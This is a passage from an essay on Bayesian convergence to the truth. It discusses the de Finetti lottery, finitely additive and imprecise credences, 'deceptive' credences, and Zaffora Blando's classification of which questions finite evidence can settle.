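The difference matters in the de Finetti lottery, an imaginary lottery named after the statistician Bruno de Finetti. It has one ticket for every whole number, and every ticket has the same chance of winning. That chance can't be positive, because enough tickets would then have a total probability above 1, so it must be 0. Under countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins is then 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, even though one is sure to win. Countable additivity therefore rules out the lottery, while finite additivity allows it.

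The philosopher Adam Elga uses this freedom to answer Belot. As Huttegger reports, Elga proved that someone whose credences are only finitely additive can even be certain of failing to converge to the truth.

The observer again gives credence 0.5 to a fair coin forever and 0.5 to a switch, but now the de Finetti lottery decides when the machine switches. Each possible switching time has credence 0, and so does a switch within any fixed number of tosses. Both hypotheses therefore give the same probability to every finite record, and her credence that the tails will stop remains 0.5 forever. She knows this in advance, so she is certain that she will never learn whether the machine will switch.

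Nielsen and Stewart develop Elga's idea. They need to show only that rationality permits such credences, not that they are wise. Huttegger notes that the convergence theorem still holds for some merely finitely additive credences, so giving up countable additivity doesn't force anyone to be humble.

Ruobin Gong and colleagues describe a drawback of this freedom in *Deceptive Credences* (2020). They show that the modest credences proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can be deceptive, meaning they approach certainty in a false hypothesis.

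A small change to the example produces such a deception. Suppose the observer's alternative to the switching machine is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, rather than a fair coin. In fact, the machine simulates a fair coin for 1,000 tosses and then prints heads forever. The first 1,000 tosses provide about 29 bits of evidence for the switching machine, on average. After that, each head provides 0.263 bits for the 60% coin, because she still gives a credence of 0 to the machine having switched and so expects half its results to be tails. After about 138 heads in a row, she is 99% sure of the 60% coin, and further heads make her surer.

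A long run of heads should suggest that the machine has switched, but she gave every switching time a credence of 0, which no finite amount of evidence can raise. She will also become sure of the 60% coin if it is the truth. In the words of *Deceptive Credences*, "The two cases become indistinguishable!"

Elga's defenders can reply that she foresaw this danger, and that a rational person may foresee dangers she can't avoid. Still, it is strange for her modesty to come from ignoring obvious evidence. One possible compromise is a rule between finite and countable additivity. *Beyond Finite Additivity* argues for a rule that prohibits the de Finetti lottery, but leaves open whether we should accept countable additivity in full.

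Weatherson instead gives up the assumption that a person must have a single precise credence in each claim. Suppose an observer of a coin that may be two-headed keeps every prior strictly between 0 and 1 rather than choosing one. After twenty heads, a prior of 0.001 has become 0.999, but a prior of one in a trillion has only become one in a million. If the coin is two-headed, each of her credences will eventually approach 1, but however many heads she sees, some will still be near 0. This observer isn't arrogant, but she also can't learn from a run of heads. A narrower collection of priors would let her learn more but leave less room for this kind of doubt.

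### Which questions are the hard ones?

Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and asks how widespread Belot's problem is. She classifies questions about infinite sequences by how finite evidence bears on them. The answers below are for an observer who considers every finite record possible:

| Question | Where does her credence reach the truth? |
|---|---|
| Will any of the first ten tosses land tails? | On every sequence |
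| Will a tail ever appear? | On every sequence, except perhaps the one with only heads |
| Will the tails eventually stop? | On a meagre set if her prior is open-minded |
| Is the sequence random by the standards of her own prior? | On a meagre set, for any prior a computer could calculate |

Finite evidence can settle the first question either way, but it can settle the second only if the answer is yes. Zaffora Blando proves that, for all questions of these two kinds, success has probability 1 and is also topologically typical. The same holds for estimates of any quantity that varies continuously with the sequence, such as a temperature whose binary digits appear one at a time. It also holds for questions that a suitable method could answer correctly in the limit on every sequence.

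Nobody can guarantee this for more complex questions. Zaffora Blando proves that at every higher level of complexity, some questions have a meagre set of successes. One of them is the question in the last row of the table, where "random" means random in Martin-Löf's sense. The observer is certain from the start that the sequence will be random by her own standards, and no finite record can change this, because every record could continue randomly. She is therefore wrong about every nonrandom sequence, and nonrandom sequences are topologically typical.

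This example needs no special open-mindedness, so the conflict between the two kinds of size arises more widely than Belot's original examples suggest. It also shows that the conflict has little to do with most science. Someone estimating a coin's bias, forecasting tomorrow's weather or testing whether protons ever decay doesn't need to know whether a sequence is random in this technical sense.

### How much doubt can a Bayesian have?

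A Bayesian can have plenty of doubt about her beliefs at any particular time. Before the first toss, the observer in the table of flummoxing results gives a 1.8% chance to her credence being on the wrong side of one half after ten tosses, and a 0.06% chance after twenty. If she suspects that someone designed the machine to fool her, she can give a credence of 0.1 to the sequence with tails on tosses 1, 4, 10 and so on, or to a whole family of similar tricks. But she can't give a positive probability to her revised credence going wrong forever.

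Brian Skyrms, whom Zaffora Blando quotes, thinks it makes no sense for a Bayesian agent to ask why she should believe that the real sequence isn't one on which she fails to converge to the truth. On his view, her probabilities are her degrees of belief, so she already believes it. Belot would say that this describes his complaint without answering it, because the theory allowed her no other belief.

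No finite record could prove either of them right, since a permanent failure looks the same as a temporary one at every stage. If a theory of rational belief has to guide only finite inquiries, the forced certainty does little harm. If it should also let people express doubts about the whole infinite future, Bayesians must give up either countable additivity or precise credences, and it is not yet clear that either change justifies the loss in learning.
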